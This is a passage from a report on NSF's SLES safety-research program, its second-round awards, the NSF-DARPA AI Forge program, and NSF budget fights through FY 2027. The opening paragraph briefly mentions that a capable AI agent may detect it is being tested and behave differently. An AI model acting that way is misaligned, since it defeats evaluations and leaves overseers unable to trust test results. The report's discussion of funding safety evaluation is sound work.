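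Several of the challenges would have suited SLES. DARPA wants methods that estimate the risk of rare but catastrophic failures instead of average performance, which is close to the Virginia project's purpose. It also wants models that recognize the limits of their competence and ask a person for help when the stakes are high. But a capable AI agent may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that DARPA has to address and the Virginia researchers could mostly ignore. One of DARPA's three research areas is defense against adversaries, which NSF had excluded from SLES.

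AI Forge also has a narrower purpose than SLES, which was open to civilian fields such as healthcare. NSF describes AI Forge as a way to produce breakthroughs in AI for national security. Of the 13 government sponsors on AI Forge's website, 11 are defense or intelligence bodies, and the other two are NSF and CAISI.

The terms also differ from those of an SLES grant. DARPA told universities to expect several awards a year, from $750,000 to $3 million or more. The *About AI Forge* page by GovSignals, which operates the program's website, gives a cap of $1.5 million for the first cycle, excluding computing costs. That was also the maximum for an SLES Synergy project, but AI Forge teams have 12 months to spend it, while Synergy teams had up to four years. A year is enough to test an existing idea on a large model, but short for developing a new theory and training students to work on it.

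AI Forge also selects its projects differently. The nonprofit Riverside Research collects short proposals, then a governing council invites some teams to a "Pitch Day" and picks the winners. Each university may submit only one proposal per cycle, and the lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents.

Universities have shown plenty of interest, and DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its first request for information. By fall 2026, the organizers had drawn up a second set of challenges, which GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists under four headings. The new heading, "AI Assurance", includes the challenge of justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change.

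It is less clear whether AI Forge has paid for any research. The agencies have set a maximum award and invited proposals, and GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions, but it shows no active projects or published outcomes. The GovSignals page is undated, so the first teams may have started since it was written.

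## Whether the program continued under later NSF budgets

NSF stopped taking proposals for SLES after two rounds, as it had planned from the start. In the 2023 solicitation, NSF defined "the life of this program" as FY 2023 and FY 2024 and set the second deadline for January 16, 2024. NSF now lists the program as archived, though some of its grants are due to run until at least September 2027.

The last deadline fell a year before President Trump returned to office, so his proposed cuts to NSF did not close the program. They may have affected whether NSF renewed or replaced it, but NSF gives no reason on the archived page for not holding a third round. Some grantees may have hoped for one, since *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the participants' report on the February 2025 workshop, calls the 2023 and 2024 competitions the "first two iterations".

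### The second round

CPS-VO, an online hub for research on cyber-physical systems, lists two of the second-round awards, both dated October 1, 2024 to September 30, 2027.

Tianyi Zhang of Purdue University leads award 2416835, on autonomous vehicles in near-collisions. A self-driving car typically has separate software modules to identify objects, predict where they will move and plan the route. If the car brakes too late, any of the three could be the cause. Zhang's project uses "whitebox" testing, in which researchers examine the software's internals instead of only watching what the vehicle does. Unlike the University of Virginia's first-round project, it also covers debugging and repair.

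Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech leads award 2415479, which combines two kinds of reinforcement learning. Model-based learning builds a model of how the world responds to actions and uses it to plan, while model-free learning finds out by trial which actions work. Vamvoudakis explains in Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* that his team would use a learned model to forecast the results of a safe policy and adjust the system's actions to match. For example, the model might predict that a drone in a strong wind will drift toward a telephone pole, and the drone would change altitude before it gets close. He also wants the method to converge within a time fixed in advance, because a guarantee that holds only after unlimited learning would not protect a drone in flight.

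Georgia Tech received $400,000. The award's title includes "Collaborative Research", so at least one other institution probably holds a separate part of the project. NSF had planned to spend $10 million on about nine awards in this round, but its archived page doesn't give the total it awarded. Both projects are about autonomous machines, like most of the first round. They may not be representative of the second round, because they are listed on a site for cyber-physical systems, which would not normally include a project on chatbots.

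### What still runs

SLES made standard grants, for which NSF commits the full amount at the start. A team with a 2024 award can therefore keep working in 2027 even if NSF adds no more money to the program. The solicitation assigned the second round's money to FY 2024, so the October 1, 2024 start date, though it is the first day of FY 2025, isn't evidence of a third year of funding.

Foundation projects could last up to three years, so any that began in October 2023 would end by September 2026 unless extended. Arizona State's part of the Michigan-led project is scheduled to run until September 2027, and a four-year Synergy project from the second round could last until the fall of 2028. NSF can end a grant early, and these planned dates do not show whether it has done so with any SLES award.

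It is less clear whether the program has a successor. The clearest successor would be a new NSF program that again required every applicant to state an end-to-end safety property and support it with rigorous evidence, but NSF does not name one on the archived page. NSF and DARPA's AI Forge covers several of the same problems, but for national security. Researchers may also be able to propose safety work to NSF's general computing programs, since the agency still lists robustness among its AI topics.

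### Requests and appropriations since FY 2025

For two years the White House has tried to cut NSF's budget by more than half. Congress refused the first time and seems likely to refuse again.

| Fiscal year | President's request | Enacted by Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10.18 billion | $9.06 billion |
| 2026 | $3.90 billion | $8.75 billion |
| 2027 | $3.96 billion | Not settled by late November 2026 |

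In March 2025, Congress extended the previous year's funding instead of adopting the Biden administration's FY 2025 request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). Trump then canceled $234 million for major equipment and construction that Congress had labeled emergency spending, because he did not accept that label. This left NSF with $8.83 billion.

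For FY 2026, the House Appropriations Committee proposed $7 billion for NSF and its Senate counterpart proposed $9 billion. The final law was much closer to the Senate figure. In April 2026, the White House made almost the same request as the year before, plus $900 million for an Antarctic icebreaker. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*, notes that the request also revived other proposals Congress had rejected.

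The House and Senate appropriations committees are again far apart on NSF's budget for FY 2027. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, reports that the Senate committee's draft, published on November 12, 2026, gives NSF a modest increase, while House appropriators backed a 20 percent cut. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts, puts the Senate figure at about $8.83 billion and the House figure at about $7 billion. NSF is operating under a stopgap measure through December 11, according to Smith (2026) in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*.

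Congress usually sets sums for NSF's main accounts and leaves the agency some freedom to divide them. NSF can therefore shrink CISE, the directorate that ran SLES, even when Congress protects the total. *TIP Was Sold as an Addition* (Widder 2026) finds that NSF's research account was the same size in FY 2026 as in FY 2024, but that the six traditional research directorates, including CISE, lost a combined 16 percent. Congress had said that no directorate should fall by more than 5 percent, but all six fell by more than that. The directorate for technology and partnerships gained the most, at 46 percent. In its FY 2027 draft, the Senate committee objects that the administration ignored the earlier limits, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation.

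### AI funding within the requests

The White House has prioritized AI in both of its budget requests, but not computer science as a whole. The figures below come from NSF's *National Science Foundation Summary Table*, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* and *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). The first two columns show what NSF planned to spend with the money Congress had provided.

| | FY 2024 plan | FY 2025 plan | FY 2026 request | FY 2027 request |
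|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISE | $989.35 million | $932.72 million | $346.27 million | $346.27 million |
| AI across NSF | $635.65 million | $965.18 million | $655.23 million | $655.23 million |

The White House requested exactly the same amount for AI in both years. That amount is 3 percent above the FY 2024 figure but 32 percent below NSF's planned AI spending for FY 2025. Some of the roughly 50 percent increase from FY 2024 to FY 2025 may come from counting more projects as AI, and NSF warns that its AI figures overlap with other topics and programs.

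Despite the 3 percent increase, the FY 2026 request would have cut CISE's AI funding from $342 million to $285 million. It would have raised AI funding from $20 million to $50 million in biology and from $2 million to $24 million in the geosciences, so the new money would have gone largely to sciences that use AI as a tool. AI would have made up 82 percent of CISE's budget, up from 35 percent in FY 2024, leaving little for anything else.

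NSF's account of its AI spending for FY 2026 names the AI institutes and the NAIRR pilot, but not SLES. The omission is weak evidence of a turn away from safety, because SLES had already completed its two planned years and NSF names only a handful of programs, most of them far larger than SLES.

### How much the program cost

A lack of AI funding probably did not prevent a third round. The program's planned $10 million for FY 2024 was 1.6 percent of the $635.65 million that NSF planned to spend on AI that year. NSF's own share was probably smaller. If the planned $20 million included Open Philanthropy's $5 million, and NSF spent that contribution evenly over the two years, NSF paid $7.5 million a year, or 1.2 percent.

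Both percentages use planned spending and assume that NSF counted SLES in its AI total. They also depend on what else NSF counts as AI. NSF states on its website that it invests over $700 million a year in AI, and $10 million would be at most 1.4 percent of that. It was 2.9 percent of CISE's AI funding alone. The AI institutes and other programs also paid for some safety research, so none of these figures is the share of NSF's AI budget that went to safety.

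A third round of the same size would have taken 1.0 percent of NSF's planned AI spending in FY 2025, and would take only 1.5 percent even under the White House's FY 2027 request. NSF could have afforded one if it had ranked safety high enough, though CISE would have found it harder to pay for than these NSF-wide figures suggest.

### The case for a dedicated program

The participants in the February 2025 workshop wanted "a research program focused on AI safety". They argued that companies neglect safety because it is hard to make money from. They also argued that the problem needs four research communities that have only begun to work on it, each from its own perspective: researchers who study how people interact with AI, machine learning theorists, builders of large general-purpose models, and specialists in formal methods, who check systems against precise requirements.

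Suppose a hospital wants an AI system that recommends drug doses. A formal-methods team might prove that the system never recommends more than the maximum dose for the patient's weight. The proof won't protect a patient if the model misreads the weight in a doctor's note, so the hospital also needs a theorist to measure how often such errors occur and a model builder to reduce them. If doctors approve every recommendation without reading it, someone also has to study how the system should present its uncertainty.

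The participants also found it difficult to combine statistical guarantees across a large system, especially one that mixes AI with ordinary software. For example, ten teams might each show that one component of a drone works on at least 99 percent of flights. Unless the engineers know that the failures tend to coincide, they have to assume that the components could fail on different flights, so they can guarantee only 90 percent for the whole drone. A funder that supported the ten projects separately could get ten good results and still have no one working on the whole drone. SLES reduced this risk by requiring every applicant to address end-to-end safety.

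The participants envisioned a broader program than SLES. One of their four working groups dealt with attacks and defenses, which NSF had excluded from SLES. They also treated safety "with respect to people" as a separate category, since people may see a system as unsafe even when it meets its technical requirements. They stressed that harm depends on context. For example, a robot that spills water does more harm in the home of someone who needs assistance than in a laboratory.

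Many of the workshop's participants could expect to benefit from another program, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong. Rajeev Alur, who led the SpecsRL project, organized the workshop, and the participants included other SLES grantees from both rounds. Six NSF employees also took part, two of whom were contacts for SLES.

The first round also gives reason for caution about the second argument. Because SLES had mostly attracted control and formal-methods researchers, the organizers had to invite many of the machine-learning theorists and language researchers from outside the program. A dedicated program does not bring separate communities together unless its rules make that happen. NSF could, for instance, have required each team to include members from at least two communities.

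### The case for funding safety within general AI research

In its accounts of AI spending, NSF describes funding robustness and reliability as ordinary parts of AI research. This is an alternative to a dedicated program, though NSF does not argue against having one. For FY 2026, NSF promised to support "explainability and robustness of AI-based decision-making", along with software engineering for reliable AI programs. For FY 2027, it dropped software engineering and replaced "explainability" with "interpretability" and "control", which matches the research program in the White House's AI Action Plan. The word "safety" does not appear in either year's account.

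The argument about markets can also support this approach. NSF justifies its fundamental AI research in general by saying that AI should serve broad public interests and not follow "near-term market forces" alone. If companies neglect many kinds of long-term research, their neglect of safety research is a reason to fund it publicly, but not necessarily through a separate program.

General programs can also adapt more easily. NSF wrote the rules for SLES in early 2023. Two years later, the workshop participants were asking how to defend AI agents and models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1. A broad AI program could take up these subjects without a new solicitation. The participants also wanted designers to treat safety as a main goal from the start, which may be easier if the people who design learning systems and those who study their safety apply to the same program.

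However, robustness is only part of what SLES required. A team could propose making an image classifier better at reading blurred photographs without saying what a car using it must never do. NSF would have returned that proposal under the SLES rules, but a general program could reasonably fund it. General funding also makes safety spending hard to track, because NSF does not break down its AI total by research topic.

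Safety researchers would also face more competition if Congress accepted the White House's budget. NSF estimated that it would fund 18 percent of research grant proposals in FY 2025 but only 7 percent under the FY 2027 request. A separate program would protect some money for safety but leave less for other research. Competition would be much lower under either committee's bill for FY 2027, since even the House version would give NSF over $3 billion more than the White House requested.
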